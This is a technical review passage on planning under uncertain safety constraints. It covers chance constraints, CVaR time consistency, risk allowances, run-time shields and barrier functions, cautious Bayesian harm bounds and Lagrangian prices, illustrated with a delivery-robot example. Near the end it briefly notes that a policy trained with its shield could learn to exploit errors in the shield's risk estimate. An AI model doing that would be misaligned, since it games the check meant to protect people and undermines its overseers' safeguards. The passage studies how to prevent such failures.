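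This inconsistency can reduce the robot's reward. Suppose turning back at the tape damages the part, for a total reward of −30. A robot that expects to carry on past the tape values Medium at 8 and prefers it to Long at 5. If it then reapplies the limit at the tape, it turns back in a tenth of its runs and earns 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 30 = 4.2 on average. This is less than 5, so a robot that foresaw turning back would take Long.

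### How often the risk can rise

Let q_t be the probability, given everything the agent has seen up to time t, that its plan breaks the true limit at some point in the run. The plan may include reactions to what the agent sees, as long as the agent does not change the plan itself. Bayes' rule then implies

E[ q_{t+1} | everything seen up to t ] = q_t

The agent's estimate is a martingale, which means that its expected future value equals its current value. New information can raise or lower the estimate, but if the agent expected it to rise on average, the agent would already have reason to raise it.

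This limits how often a low risk can turn into a high one. Suppose the agent records q_t the first time it reaches a level x, or records its final value if it never gets there. The average of the recorded values is still q₀, and each run that reaches x contributes at least x. Therefore

P( q_t ever reaches x ) ≤ q₀ / x

If a plan's risk starts at 0.05, the probability that it ever reaches 0.50 is at most 0.10, which is exactly how often the robot sees the tape. The probability that it ever reaches 0.10, where a fresh limit starts to bind, is at most 0.50. If a plan uses the whole limit from the start, this second bound is 1, and any observation that raises the risk puts the plan over the limit.

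The bound relies on the posterior being accurate, so it can also be used to check that accuracy. If risk estimates that start at 0.05 reach 0.50 in a quarter of a large set of unrelated tasks, the posterior understated the risk.

### Why CVaR fails Bellman's principle

Bellman's principle is that the remaining steps of an optimal plan are optimal for the situation the agent has reached. Dynamic programming depends on this principle because it solves a problem backwards from the last step. *Coherent multiperiod risk adjusted values and Bellman's principle* (Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues, 2007) uses a small tree to show that CVaR does not satisfy the principle. The tree first goes up or down with equal probability, and each branch then has three equally likely final values. A position is acceptable if the lowest two-thirds of its final values average at least 0.

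| What is known | Possible final values | Average of the worst two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| First stage went up | −10, 12, 14 | 1 |
| First stage went down | −20, 22, 22 | 1 |
| Nothing yet | All six | −1 |

The position is unacceptable at the start but will be acceptable after the first stage, whichever branch occurs. The initial calculation uses the worst two-thirds of all six values, which are −20, −10, 12 and 14. Three of these come from the upper branch and one from the lower, whereas the later calculations use the worst two values from each branch.

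*On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming* (Shapiro, 2008) traces the problem to the threshold η in the CVaR formula. The planner chooses η at the start, based on every branch, and later decisions still depend on it. Shapiro's principle is that an optimal decision should not depend on scenarios that can no longer happen.

A chance constraint violates this principle too. Suppose the robot also faces some risk when there is no tape. If that risk is 0.05, the total risk is 0.095 and the robot is allowed to continue past the tape. If it is 0.06, the total is 0.104 and the robot is not allowed to continue, although the risk beyond the tape is 0.50 in both cases.

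Artzner and colleagues also identify which coherent risk measures are time consistent. A coherent measure is equivalent to taking the worst average over a set of probability distributions. It is time consistent exactly when using one distribution from the set for the early steps and another for the later ones always gives a distribution that is also in the set. Sets with this property are the rectangular sets described earlier, so consistency can require the agent to guard against combinations that the evidence excludes, such as two delicate floors.

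### Committing to the initial plan

One response is for the agent to follow its initial plan whatever it sees, reacting only in ways the plan already specifies. This makes sense when the designer cares about how often runs end in a violation. A robot that carries on past the tape earns a reward of 8 and violates the constraint in 5 per cent of runs, which is within the risk limit the designer accepted. Turning back would lower that rate but give up reward. The designer can also test a fixed plan in advance.

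However, the limit then does little to control the risk in any particular situation. The robot could carry on even if the tape proved that a violation was certain, because the probability of encountering tape is only 0.10 and the overall risk would therefore be 0.10 × 1 = 0.10. The runs without tape do nothing to protect a person standing beyond it. Commitment also prevents the agent from using evidence that its designers did not foresee. Commitment is easiest to defend when the harm is small and spread over many runs.

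### Carrying the remaining allowance

The agent can instead keep the initial limit but replan within whatever remains of it. Carpentier and colleagues do this by adding the remaining allowance z, which starts at δ, to the state. After each observation, the planner may raise z in some branches and lower it in others, as long as its average over the branches stays the same. At the end, z must be at least 1 in any run that violated the constraint and at least 0 in every other run. Together, these conditions keep the overall probability of violation at or below δ.

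In the tape example, the robot starts with a risk allowance of 0.10. The branch with tape has probability 0.10, so giving it an allowance of 0.50 uses 0.05 of the total. That leaves 0.05 / 0.90, or about 0.056, for the branch without tape, where the robot can use it to take another risk later. Because the allowance is part of the state, ordinary dynamic programming finds the best action for every combination of situation and allowance, and the resulting plan is time consistent.

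Carpentier and colleagues tested the method on a simulated dam that sells electricity over 12 periods and must finish at least half full with probability 0.90. They compared it with a fixed Lagrange multiplier, which applies a constant penalty for missing the target. From the normal starting level, the two methods earned almost the same and reached the target with probabilities of 0.896 and 0.903. They then started both policies in period 3 with the dam only a quarter full.

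| Policy | Revenue from period 3 | Probability of reaching the target |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed multiplier | 92.0 | 0.833 |
| Allowance in the state, set to require 0.90 | 87.7 | 0.902 |

The fixed multiplier was correct for only one starting point. Primal-dual training has the same weakness, because a multiplier that enforces a limit from the usual starting state may not enforce it from another.

The extra state slows planning, particularly with several limits, because each needs its own allowance. In some dry runs of the dam experiment, the policy also abandoned the target and sold as much water as it could. A probability limit gives the agent no reason to reduce the damage once a violation is certain. This may be tolerable for a water level, but a robot that has hit one person must still avoid hitting another. Adding a cap on expected cost or CVaR to the probability limit would preserve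 the incentive to limit further damage.

Carrying the allowance, like commitment, permits a high risk in an unlucky branch. A designer who objects to this can add a ceiling on later risk, for example by combining an initial limit of 0.10 with a maximum of 0.25 at any later point. The robot would then have to turn back at the tape, but it could account for this when first choosing its route. For physical harm, the initial limit is not enough without the ceiling, because the ceiling limits the risk to whoever is exposed in the branch that actually occurs.

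### Nested risk measures

A nested risk measure works backwards through the plan. It calculates the risk of the last stage given what the agent will know by then, treats that risk as a cost in the stage before, and repeats the calculation back to the first stage. Yu and Shen (2024), in *On the Value of Risk-Averse Multistage Stochastic Programming in Capacity Planning*, restate the formal requirement that Ruszczyński set out in 2010. If two sequences of costs are identical until some step, and the first is no riskier than the second from that step on, then the first must be no riskier when judged from the start. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that only measures built by repeating one-step measures meet this requirement.

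The best argument for nesting is that the agent's present and future judgements agree, so it never makes a plan it will later reject. Shapiro shows that the method also yields ordinary dynamic programming equations, without an allowance in the state. There is a small exception to this consistency when several plans tie. *Decomposability and time consistency of risk averse multistage programs* (2018) notes that nesting guarantees consistent plans if the best plan is unique or if any improvement in outcomes lowers the measured risk. CVaR ignores improvements outside the tail, so a plan may tie for best despite poor decisions in those branches.

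Nesting can make the robot more cautious with each stage. At a 10 per cent tail, Long's CVaR is 0.2, all of it from the cost of 2 under D. Suppose a light on the route comes on in a tenth of runs, and D then has probability 0.10. Once the light is on, the worst 10 per cent consists entirely of D, so the CVaR is 2. At the start, the worst 10 per cent consists of the runs in which the light comes on, so the nested CVaR is also 2. This exceeds the cap of 1, and the robot waits. Without the light it would take Long, although the light changes neither the overall probability of D nor the cost of Long. With a third stage of the same kind, a one-in-a-thousand event would count in full.

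The nested figure is therefore hard to interpret, because it depends on when information arrives as well as on how likely each cost is. *Time consistency of dynamic risk measures* (2012) proves that this dependence on timing is almost unavoidable. When coherent risk measures that each depend only on the distribution of costs are nested, the expectation and the maximum are the only results that also depend only on that distribution. A designer who wants both consistency and a figure that depends only on probabilities and costs can use only the risk-neutral rule or the worst case.

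Nesting can also reduce caution. In the tree of Artzner and colleagues, both first-stage branches have a value of 1, so the nested value is 1 and the position is acceptable, even though it is unacceptable under ordinary CVaR, which gives it a value of −1.

An agent also becomes less cautious as it gathers evidence. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR over the posterior at every dynamic programming step, for an agent learning how its environment behaves. In its analysis, the adjustment for uncertainty shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of observations. But a robot that always avoids an area it is unsure about may never make the observations that would reduce its caution there.

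### Plans that anticipate learning

A warning sign can make a risky route usable if turning back loses little reward. Suppose δ is 0.02 and turning back at the tape gives a total reward of −1. A planner that considers only complete routes rejects Medium, because its risk is 0.05, and takes Long for a reward of 5. A planner that accounts for what the tape would reveal can set off on Medium and turn back if it sees any. This plan never breaks the limit, and its expected reward is 0.9 × 8 − 0.1 × 1 = 7.1.

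To find such plans, the planner has to treat its belief as part of the state, which gives a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. In *Risk-Averse Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes maximise the CVaR of total reward in this setting by framing the problem as a game against an opponent that makes bad outcomes more likely. For a tail fraction α, the opponent can multiply the probability of any complete history by at most 1/α. It can use this budget to raise the probability of unfavourable environments, of bad luck within an environment, or of both. The planner tracks the remaining budget and searches a tree of possible actions and observations.

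The method was tested on two simulated tasks, with 2,000 runs for each planner. In the first, a gambler starts with 10 units and can bet up to six times, with an unknown probability of winning that averages 0.91. In the second, a car crosses a town whose four types of road have unknown travel times. Each cell in the table below gives the average reward in the worst 20 per cent of runs, then the average over all runs. All the planners except the first aimed to maximise the average in the worst 20 per cent.

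| Planner | Betting | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises average reward | 17.1 / 59.4 | 21.5 / 50.2 |
| CVaR, using the average environment | 19.3 / 39.9 | 20.4 / 36.6 |
| CVaR with belief, policy gradient | 19.9 / 46.7 | 24.7 / 49.7 |
| CVaR with belief, tree search | 20.1 / 46.8 | 27.8 / 38.3 |

In the betting task, the differences among the three CVaR planners are within the margin of error. In the driving task, tree search clearly had the best tail outcomes, but policy gradient achieved about half of tree search's improvement over the risk-neutral planner with almost no loss of average reward.

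Tracking the belief made the clearest difference when the target was the worst 3 per cent of betting runs. Tree search almost never bet and finished those runs with 9.98 units, while the planner that used the average environment finished them with nothing. With a known winning probability of 0.91, the chance of losing six bets in a row is about one in 1.8 million. Under the actual belief it is 1.9 per cent, because the first losses raise the probability that the game is a bad one and that more losses will follow. The true environments came from the planner's prior, so the experiment does not show what happens when that prior is wrong.

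The theory behind the method has a flaw. *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) shows that dynamic programs which carry the tail fraction in the state can give the wrong answer. In its counterexample, an agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first, it can take a reward of 0 or a gamble that loses 50 with probability 0.4 and wins 100 otherwise. The second gives a reward of 10. The average of the worst half of outcomes is 0 if the agent takes the 0 and −14 if it gambles. The dynamic program returns 4, which no policy can achieve.

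The error arises because the program lets the agent choose its action after the opponent has decided how much weight to put on each state. Using a finer grid of tail fractions does not remove it. Hau and colleagues list Rigter and colleagues' method among those whose claims of optimality the result refutes. The measured rewards are still valid because they come from simulated runs, but they do not show how close the planner came to the best possible policy. Carrying the accumulated reward in the state instead of the tail fraction remains correct, as does a similar program for value-at-risk, the quantile that a chance constraint limits.

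### What repeated replanning guarantees

Many agents replan as they go and allow each new plan the full risk limit. This does not cap the risk of the whole run, as with the replanning quadrotor of Chou and colleagues. Suppose every plan has a risk of 0.10, and the robot replans each time it has incurred a risk of 0.05. After ten such stages with independent constraints, the probability of at least one violation is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.40.

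An agent can avoid this by carrying its remaining risk allowance from one stage to the next. If its allowance is b and it safely completes a stage with risk p, its new allowance is (b − p) / (1 − p). Starting from 0.10, the robot has 0.053 left after the first stage and 0.003 after the second, which is too little for a third.

A simpler rule also limits the risk over the whole run. The agent switches to a new plan only if, given what it knows now, the new plan is no more likely than the old one to end in a violation. The estimated risk then stays the same on average between switches and never rises at a switch, so the overall probability of violation is at most the risk of the first plan. The rule needs no extra state, but it can be too strict after good news. If the robot sees no tape, the risk of Medium falls to 0, so the robot cannot switch to any plan that carries a risk, although the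 allowance method would still permit a risk of 0.056.

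## Checking each action at run time instead of planning for safety in advance

An agent can also leave its policy as it is and use a shield, a component that checks each action just before the agent takes it. The policy proposes an action, a model estimates its risk, and the shield either allows the action or replaces it with a safer one. If the delivery robot's shield blocks any option whose probability of exceeding the cap is above 0.10, it will block Short, whose probability is 0.20. The robot's reward then depends on the replacement, since Medium would pass the check and earn 8, while Wait would earn nothing.

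### Why checking the next state is not enough

A shield must block actions that lead to states from which a violation is unavoidable, as well as actions that lead directly to a forbidden state. For example, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 25 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by 8 metres per second every second. If it is heading for a wall 15 metres away and can only brake, it will crash whatever the driver does, even though it will not hit the wall in the next tenth of a second. A shield that checked only whether the next state was forbidden would not intervene until a crash was already unavoidable.

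A competent driver avoids both the wall and any state from which hitting it is inevitable, so demonstrations contain evidence about those states too. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that inferring a constraint from safe demonstrations recovers the states where failure is inevitable, rather than only those where it has already happened. A shield can then check the next state against this learned set. However, the set depends on the dynamics of the system that produced the demonstrations. A lorry with half the car's braking power needs 50 metres to stop from the same speed, twice as far as the car, so a shield learned from the car would let the lorry get too close to the wall.

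### Invariant sets and barrier functions

A shield needs an invariant set of states, meaning that from every state in the set, the agent has an action that keeps it inside the set. If the set contains no forbidden states, an agent that starts inside it and always takes such an action will never violate the constraint.

A control barrier function B(x) describes such a set with one number, which is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The shield permits an action only if

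dB/dt ≥ −α B(x)

where dB/dt is the rate at which B changes and α is a positive constant. Suppose a robot can set its speed directly, B is its distance in metres from a forbidden zone, and α is 1 per second. It may approach at up to 3 metres per second when it is 3 metres away, but at no more than 0.5 metres per second when it is half a metre away. If the proposed action fails the test, the shield uses the closest action that passes.

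Designers can derive the barrier function B when they know the forbidden states and the dynamics. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (Yang and Sibai, 2025) trains a neural network to represent B when the forbidden states are unknown. The method needs the system's dynamics, safe demonstrations, and a reference controller that heads for the goal without accounting for safety. It runs the controller with the current filter and trains a constraint network to distinguish the states this controller visits from those the expert visits. States that the controller visits but the expert does not are probably forbidden. The constraint network then labels new simulated states as safe or unsafe, and the method trains B on these labels.

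Yang and Sibai tested the method on four simulated tasks. A point robot and a fixed-speed car each had to go around an obstacle, an inverted pendulum had to stay within limits, and a quadrotor had to avoid the ground. The table gives the percentage of runs that entered a forbidden state, then the percentage that succeeded. ROCBF is an earlier method that treats the edge of the demonstrated region as unsafe.

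| Task | ROCBF | Labels from learned constraint | True safety labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot | 0.0 / 9.8 | 0.0 / 80.6 | 0.0 / 86.2 |
| Inverted pendulum | 5.0 / 95.0 | 0.2 / 99.8 | 0.6 / 99.4 |
| Car | 69.3 / 6.4 | 1.8 / 97.6 | 0.3 / 99.6 |
| Quadrotor | 75.0 / 0.0 | 17.1 / 77.2 | 1.5 / 98.0 |

The learned constraint worked nearly as well as the true labels in three tasks, but the quadrotor still crashed in about one run in six. These results came from a shortcut, training the barrier function only in the last round. Training it in every round reduced the quadrotor's crash rate to 9.3 per cent. The demonstrations came from controllers that already had barrier functions, so human demonstrations might give worse results.

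The method also gives a single barrier function with no measure of uncertainty, and its performance is highly sensitive to the cut-off between safe and unsafe labels. Learning a separate barrier function for each hypothesis would not be enough to handle a posterior. A moving car might be able to steer right to avoid a possible obstacle on the left, or left to avoid one on the right, but have no action that avoids both. Each hypothesis then has its own invariant set, but the overlap of these sets is not invariant. The shield needs one invariant set that avoids everything forbidden under any hypothesis it covers.

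### Keeping an escape route

Computing an invariant set in advance is difficult for complex systems. A predictive safety filter instead searches for a safe plan at every step. *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that looks for a short plan that respects the limits, ends in a small set of states known to be safe, and begins with an action as close as possible to the proposed one. If the filter finds such a plan, the agent takes the plan's first action. Otherwise, the agent follows the rest of the last such plan the filter found.

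The filter allows for uncertainty about the dynamics by using a credible region of a Bayesian posterior. It tightens the limits for later steps of each plan, where prediction errors can build up, and keeps plans out of areas where the model is too uncertain. The unknown parameters stay the same at every step, so the chosen probability of safety covers the whole run. An agent could treat an uncertain constraint the same way. If all its escape plans satisfied every candidate constraint in a fixed 99 per cent credible set, and the posterior and dynamics were accurate, the probability of violating the true constraint would be at most 1 per cent over the whole run.

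In a simulation, a learning controller had to swing a pendulum up to 180 degrees without passing 185. With the filter, it succeeded after eight attempts, or about 30 seconds of experience, without breaking a limit. Without the filter, it broke the limits. The filter intervened less often as the model improved.

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, warn that even small departures from the model's assumptions can make a run-time safety filter fail. They add a relaxed planning problem that always has a solution and guides the system back to states where the original filter works. *When World Models Lie* (2026) adjusts the filter by comparing the model's predictions with what happened, using the differences to set a range of possible errors, and planning for the worst case in that range.

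### Limits per action and limits per run

In many settings, every useful action has some chance of leading to harm, and a shield that allows no avoidable risk will block most of them. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. For each action, they calculate the lowest achievable probability of a later violation, assuming that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. An action passes if

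δ × its risk ≤ the risk of the safest action

At δ = 0.5, the shield allows an action up to twice as risky as the safest one. A higher δ makes the shield stricter, whereas it makes a chance constraint looser.

In tests on the game Pac-Man, the shield used a model of the ghosts learned from their behaviour and looked ten steps ahead. In a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won during training from 4 to 84 per cent. In a larger maze with three ghosts, the share rose only from 1 to 7 per cent, because looking ten steps ahead was not enough to keep the player from being surrounded.

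The calculation assumes safe behaviour after each risky action, but the policy may propose another risky action at the next step, so the total risk can exceed any limit intended for the whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) proves that no shield can both always enforce a limit on total risk and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

Their proof uses a case like the following. A robot enters one of two rooms with equal probability, and each room contains a switch that always causes harm when pressed. The limit on total risk is 0.5. A policy that presses the switch in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but one that presses it in both does not. When the robot is about to press the switch in one room, the shield cannot determine whether the robot would have pressed the switch in the other. If the shield allows the action in both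 rooms, the total risk can reach 1. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with a policy that presses only that room's switch and therefore meets the limit.

Heck and colleagues respond with shields whose decisions depend on the history of the run. Before permitting another risky action after a given history, the method checks that even the most dangerous policy the shield would allow stays within the total risk limit. They set this limit to 0.20 and tested several shields on a simulated delivery drone whose policy ignored safety.

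| Shield | Probability of a violation | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| No avoidable risk | 0.000 | 21% |
| Limit on the added risk of each action | 0.240 | 100% |
| History-based, built from logs | 0.200 | 66% |
| History-based, built during operation | 0.160 | 54% |

Without a shield, the probability of a violation was also 0.240, so the limit on each action had no effect. The history-based shields allowed far more actions than the strictest shield while still meeting the limit. Their guarantee holds only if the transition probabilities are accurate.

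The shield built during operation changes its permissions only between runs. If it changed them at every step, it could permit the switch in whichever room the robot entered, and so end up permitting it in both rooms. A shield that uses a new posterior at each step has the same weakness as an agent that gives every new plan the full risk limit.

### Using a cautious theory instead of an average

Averaging harm predictions over a posterior can hide the correct one. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the hypotheses, which it calls theories, to a committee in which one unknown member is right but the others can outvote that member. In the delivery example, C and D both predict that Medium will break the limit, but the average probability of a violation is only 0.05, so a shield with a threshold of 0.10 would let Medium pass even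 if C were true.

Bengio and colleagues derive two bounds on the true probability of harm. The first is for independent observations from a fixed source. For each proposed action, the shield finds the theory τ̃ that maximises

P(τ | data) × P(harm | action, τ)

and uses that theory's prediction of harm. Suppose one theory has probability 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.05, while another has probability 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.9. The products are 0.045 and 0.09, so the shield uses the second theory's estimate of 0.9. The posterior average would be only 0.135. The second theory stops determining the estimate once its probability falls below about 0.05.

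If τ* is the true theory and has positive prior probability, then after some finite number of observations

P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ P(harm | action, τ̃)

With enough data, τ* becomes the most probable theory, so τ̃ cannot have a higher posterior probability than τ*. But τ̃ has at least as high a product of posterior probability and predicted harm, so it must predict at least as much harm as τ*.

The theorem does not specify how many observations are enough. Once there are enough, the most probable theory is the true one, and the shield could use that theory's prediction. The extra caution is therefore useful mainly before the guarantee applies. The theorem also requires the theories to predict different observations, so it would not apply to a robot that saw only walks around the left side of the obstacle.

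The second bound allows observations to depend on one another, as they do when an agent's actions affect what it sees, and it does not require the theories to predict different observations. The shield ranks the theories by posterior probability. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least α times the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is less than δ times the prior probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ

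P(harm | action, τ*) ≤ the highest P(harm | action, τ) among the theories kept

for every action at every time. The bound holds because the true theory's posterior probability is unlikely to fall far. The chance that it ever drops below δ times its prior is at most δ.

Suppose the delivery robot's four hypotheses each had a prior probability of 0.25. For δ = 0.10, α must be below 0.025. At α = 0.02, the shield keeps A, B and C and drops D, so it allows Long and blocks Short and Medium. In effect, this applies the worst-case rule over a credible set to one action at a time. The first bound would be stricter here and would only let the robot wait, because C or D would determine the estimate for any option they rule out.

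The second bound's weakness is that it depends on the prior probability of the true theory. If the true theory starts as one of a million equally probable theories, α must be below one in ten million for δ = 0.10. The shield then keeps even very improbable theories, and one of them may predict harm from almost any action. If the true theory has zero prior probability, neither guarantee holds.

Bengio and colleagues tested both rules on a simulated bandit, a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. A hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined the average rewards of the ten options, and each of the 1,024 possible lists was a theory. An episode lasted up to 25 choices, but ended early if a reward exceeded a threshold and made the bandit explode. The agent preferred options with high expected rewards, which were also the more dangerous ones.

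Over 10,000 episodes, the second rule blocked almost everything when α was near 0, with few explosions but little reward. When α was near 1, it blocked little and explosions were frequent. At values in between, it performed about as well as averaging over the posterior, sometimes better on both reward and explosions and sometimes worse on both. The first rule, whose assumptions did not hold here, was about as cautious as the second with a low α. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so a 90 per cent guarantee would require α below about 0.0001, which would make the second rule very cautious. The experiment therefore does not show that the cautious bounds improve on averaging over the posterior.

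Even a shield given the true theory allowed many explosions when its risk threshold for each action was 0.10. If every action carried that much risk, the chance of at least one explosion over 25 actions would be 93 per cent.

### Trading reward against cost as a language model writes

A method that Chittepu and colleagues published in July 2026 also acts at run time. A frozen language model generates several responses, and the method picks the one with the highest r − λc, where r is reward and c is cost. It weighs cost against reward instead of blocking actions, and a developer can change the cap on average cost just by recalculating λ.

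A high reward can still outweigh a high cost. At λ = 0.6, the method chooses a response with a reward of 5 and a cost of 3, which scores 3.2, over one with a reward of 2 and a cost of −1, which scores 2.6. If all the sampled responses are harmful, the method still returns one of them.

The same score can guide the choice of each token, the word or part of a word that the model writes next. The calibrated λ is then only a heuristic, because an exact rule would have to consider every way the text could continue. Chittepu and colleagues tested three token-level methods on a Llama model. All three scored lower than the unmodified model on helpfulness, as measured by a learned reward model. The best of the three used a network trained to predict the future reward of a partial response. The other two scored partial text without predicting future reward, which is much like checking only whether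 a car's next state is forbidden.

Choosing among complete responses worked better than any of the token-level methods. Safe RLHF, which trains the model for safety in advance instead of intervening at run time, had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness in this comparison, but it required much more computation.

### Combining a shield with a plan

A shield can work with any policy, including one designed without safety in mind. It can also use the latest posterior without retraining the policy. *AnySafe* (2025) lets the user change the constraint itself while the system is running, by supplying an image of what to avoid.

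However, the policy may not adapt to the shield. Suppose the delivery robot's shield has a threshold of 0.02 and replaces every blocked option with Wait. A policy that always proposes Short will be blocked every time, and the robot will never move. A planner with the same limit would take Long and earn 5. Jansen and colleagues loosen their shield when the agent stops making progress and restore it afterwards, which gets the agent moving but increases the risk.

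The better remedy is to train the policy with the shield, so that it learns to reach its goal using actions the shield allows. Jansen and colleagues did this in Pac-Man, as did Wabersich and Zeilinger with their pendulum. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (2023) makes the shield a differentiable part of the policy, so training can account for the shield's effect directly. This provides convergence guarantees that are missing when a shield simply rejects actions. A policy trained this way may depend on its shield, so removing the shield later could make the policy unsafe.

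A designer can also plan under a limit on total risk for the whole run and use the shield to block any action that later evidence indicates is too dangerous. If the planner accounts for how the shield will respond, it can avoid routes on which being stopped would do harm, such as Medium when turning back at the tape damages the part.

The shield adds little protection if it relies on the same mistaken information as the plan. This happened in the maze test of Mootz and colleagues when the filter shared the planner's image features. Bengio and colleagues also worry that an agent could learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate. Training a policy with its shield could encourage this, because the policy scores higher whenever it finds a rewarding action whose danger the shield underestimates.

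## Whether constraint uncertainty needs different treatment from reward uncertainty

A planner that gives forbidden acts a low reward can use every method for uncertain rewards and needs no separate cap on cost. There are still several reasons to keep cost and reward separate, but most depend on the planning rule rather than the kind of uncertainty.

### Reasons to keep them apart

A planning problem can be infeasible when policies must meet a threshold, whether on constraints or on reward. Without a minimum reward, planning with uncertain rewards always has a best policy. The robust program of Brown and colleagues, for example, always has a solution. If the designer sets a minimum, there may be no acceptable policy, just as with uncertain constraints. With a penalty of 5 per unit of cost, no option gives the delivery robot a score of at least 1 under every hypothesis, because the best score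 under D is 0. Infeasibility can be useful, since a planner that finds no acceptable plan can stop and ask, while a reward planner with no minimum returns its least bad option without warning.

For both costs and rewards, a planner needs only the mean if its criterion is an average, but needs the whole posterior if its criterion depends on the tail. A risk-neutral planner needs only the mean reward, and a planner that caps mean cost needs only the mean cost. A planner needs the whole posterior to limit the probability of violation or to maximise the worst tenth of rewards. For example, if Short cost 0.8 for certain, its mean cost would be unchanged, but its probability of exceeding the cap would fall from 0.20 to 0.

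Averaging also lets a high reward under one hypothesis offset a low reward under another. A cap on mean cost allows the same kind of offsetting, since Short meets it only because its zero cost under A offsets its cost of 4 under the other hypotheses. A limit does prevent a higher reward from making up for a cost above the limit. If Short's reward rose from 10 to 1,000, a planner with any penalty below 1,250 per unit of mean cost would take Short, but under a chance constraint with δ = 0.10, the robot would still take Medium.

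Demonstrators also play a different role when constraints are uncertain. For rewards they provide a baseline for measuring regret, whereas for constraints a demonstrator known to be safe provides a plan that meets the limit under every remaining hypothesis. If the robot saw such a person take Long, it could discard D, and worst-case planning would then select Long instead of Wait. The regret rule also selected Long when users had always taken it. But a regret baseline is useful only if the demonstrator performs well, while a feasible plan only has to be safe. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) discuss such a case in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that of replacing existing controllers, such as those of power networks, which may be inefficient but still respect safety limits.

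### What a price on cost can select

The remaining difference is whether reward can offset a violation. A planner that subtracts a penalty p for each unit of mean cost gives Short a score of 10 − 0.8p, Medium 8 − 0.6p, Long 5 − 0.02p and Wait 0. Medium beats Short only when p exceeds 10, but Long beats both once p exceeds about 6.4. No value of p therefore makes the planner choose Medium, which the robot chooses under a chance constraint with δ = 0.10.

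Randomising does not change this. A robot that took Short 74 per cent of the time and Long otherwise would have the same mean cost as Medium and an average reward of 8.72. No penalty proportional to mean cost would select Medium unless its average reward were more than 8.72.

The result does change if the price applies to something else:

| What the planner puts a price on | Short | Medium | Long | Wait |
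|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean cost | Below 6.4 | Never | 6.4 to 250 | Above 250 |
| Average amount by which cost exceeds the cap | Below 8.5 | Never | 8.5 to 500 | Above 500 |
| Amount by which mean cost exceeds the cap | Any price | Never | Never | Never |
| Probability of exceeding the cap | Below 13.3 | 13.3 to 75 | 75 to 500 | Above 500 |

Only a penalty on the violation event makes the robot choose Medium, and even that fails if Medium's reward is 6, as in the earlier example. If the robot is allowed to randomise, it chooses the same mixture of Short and Medium as under the chance constraint when the penalty is between 10 and 56 and applies if expected cost exceeds the cap under the true hypothesis.

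A planner cannot penalise this event with an ordinary reward at each step, because whether the total has passed the cap depends on earlier costs. Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, handle the same problem for random costs by adding the cost so far to the state. They prove that a policy that is optimal under a fixed penalty for exceeding the cap is also optimal under a chance constraint at some risk level. The reverse does not hold for a robot that cannot randomise, as Medium with a reward of 6 shows.

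Jiang and colleagues also give a price that is high enough to enforce a chance constraint. If the planner charges for the whole cost of any run that exceeds the cap, the price only has to reach

(best reward without the constraint − best reward with no violations) / (δ d)

For the delivery robot at δ = 0.10, the penalty is (10 − 0) / 0.10 = 100. With that penalty, the robot takes Long, which earns 3 less than Medium, although both meet the chance constraint.

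### Duality and its exceptions

The general argument for replacing limits with prices is Lagrangian duality. In an ordinary constrained Markov decision process, if some policy is strictly below the cap, then

max over π of { R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d } = min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of { R(π) − λ (C(π) − d) }

where R(π) is expected reward, C(π) is expected cost and λ is the price. With several cost hypotheses, the planner needs one price for each.

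Suppose the delivery robot may randomise and must meet the cap under all four hypotheses. Its best expected reward is 2.5, and the only nonzero Lagrange multiplier is 2.5 per unit of cost under D. With this penalty, Short, Long and Wait all score 0 and Medium scores −22. Adding the multiplier times the cap to the top score gives 2.5, as duality requires. But the multiplier doesn't determine which of the three tied options the robot should take, and Short alone costs 4 under D, which exceeds the cap.

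*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows the same problem in a monitoring task. An agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and otherwise as much time as possible in a third place between them. It can do this by tossing a coin at each step to decide its move. If the agent earns a fixed reward for being in each place, unequal rewards for the two regions make it neglect one of them. If all three rewards are equal, every policy is optimal, including one that never visits the second region.

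One solution is to keep adjusting the penalty weights (Lagrange multipliers) on the requirements while the agent operates, and to include the current weights in its state. In the long run, the agent meets the requirements with probability one and earns close to the best possible reward. This suits requirements on long-run averages but does not help a robot that makes only one delivery.

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) shows that duality can fail when the environment's dynamics are uncertain. *Efficient Policy Optimization in Robust Constrained MDPs with Iteration Complexity Guarantees* (2025) attributes this to different policies having different worst-case dynamics, which makes the set of occupancy measures non-convex. Even where duality holds, *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained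 Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) constructs a case in which the gradients for the objective and the constraint conflict. When only the cost is uncertain, the worst-case rule has none of these problems, because a policy's occupancy measure is the same under every cost hypothesis.

### The case for using a price anyway

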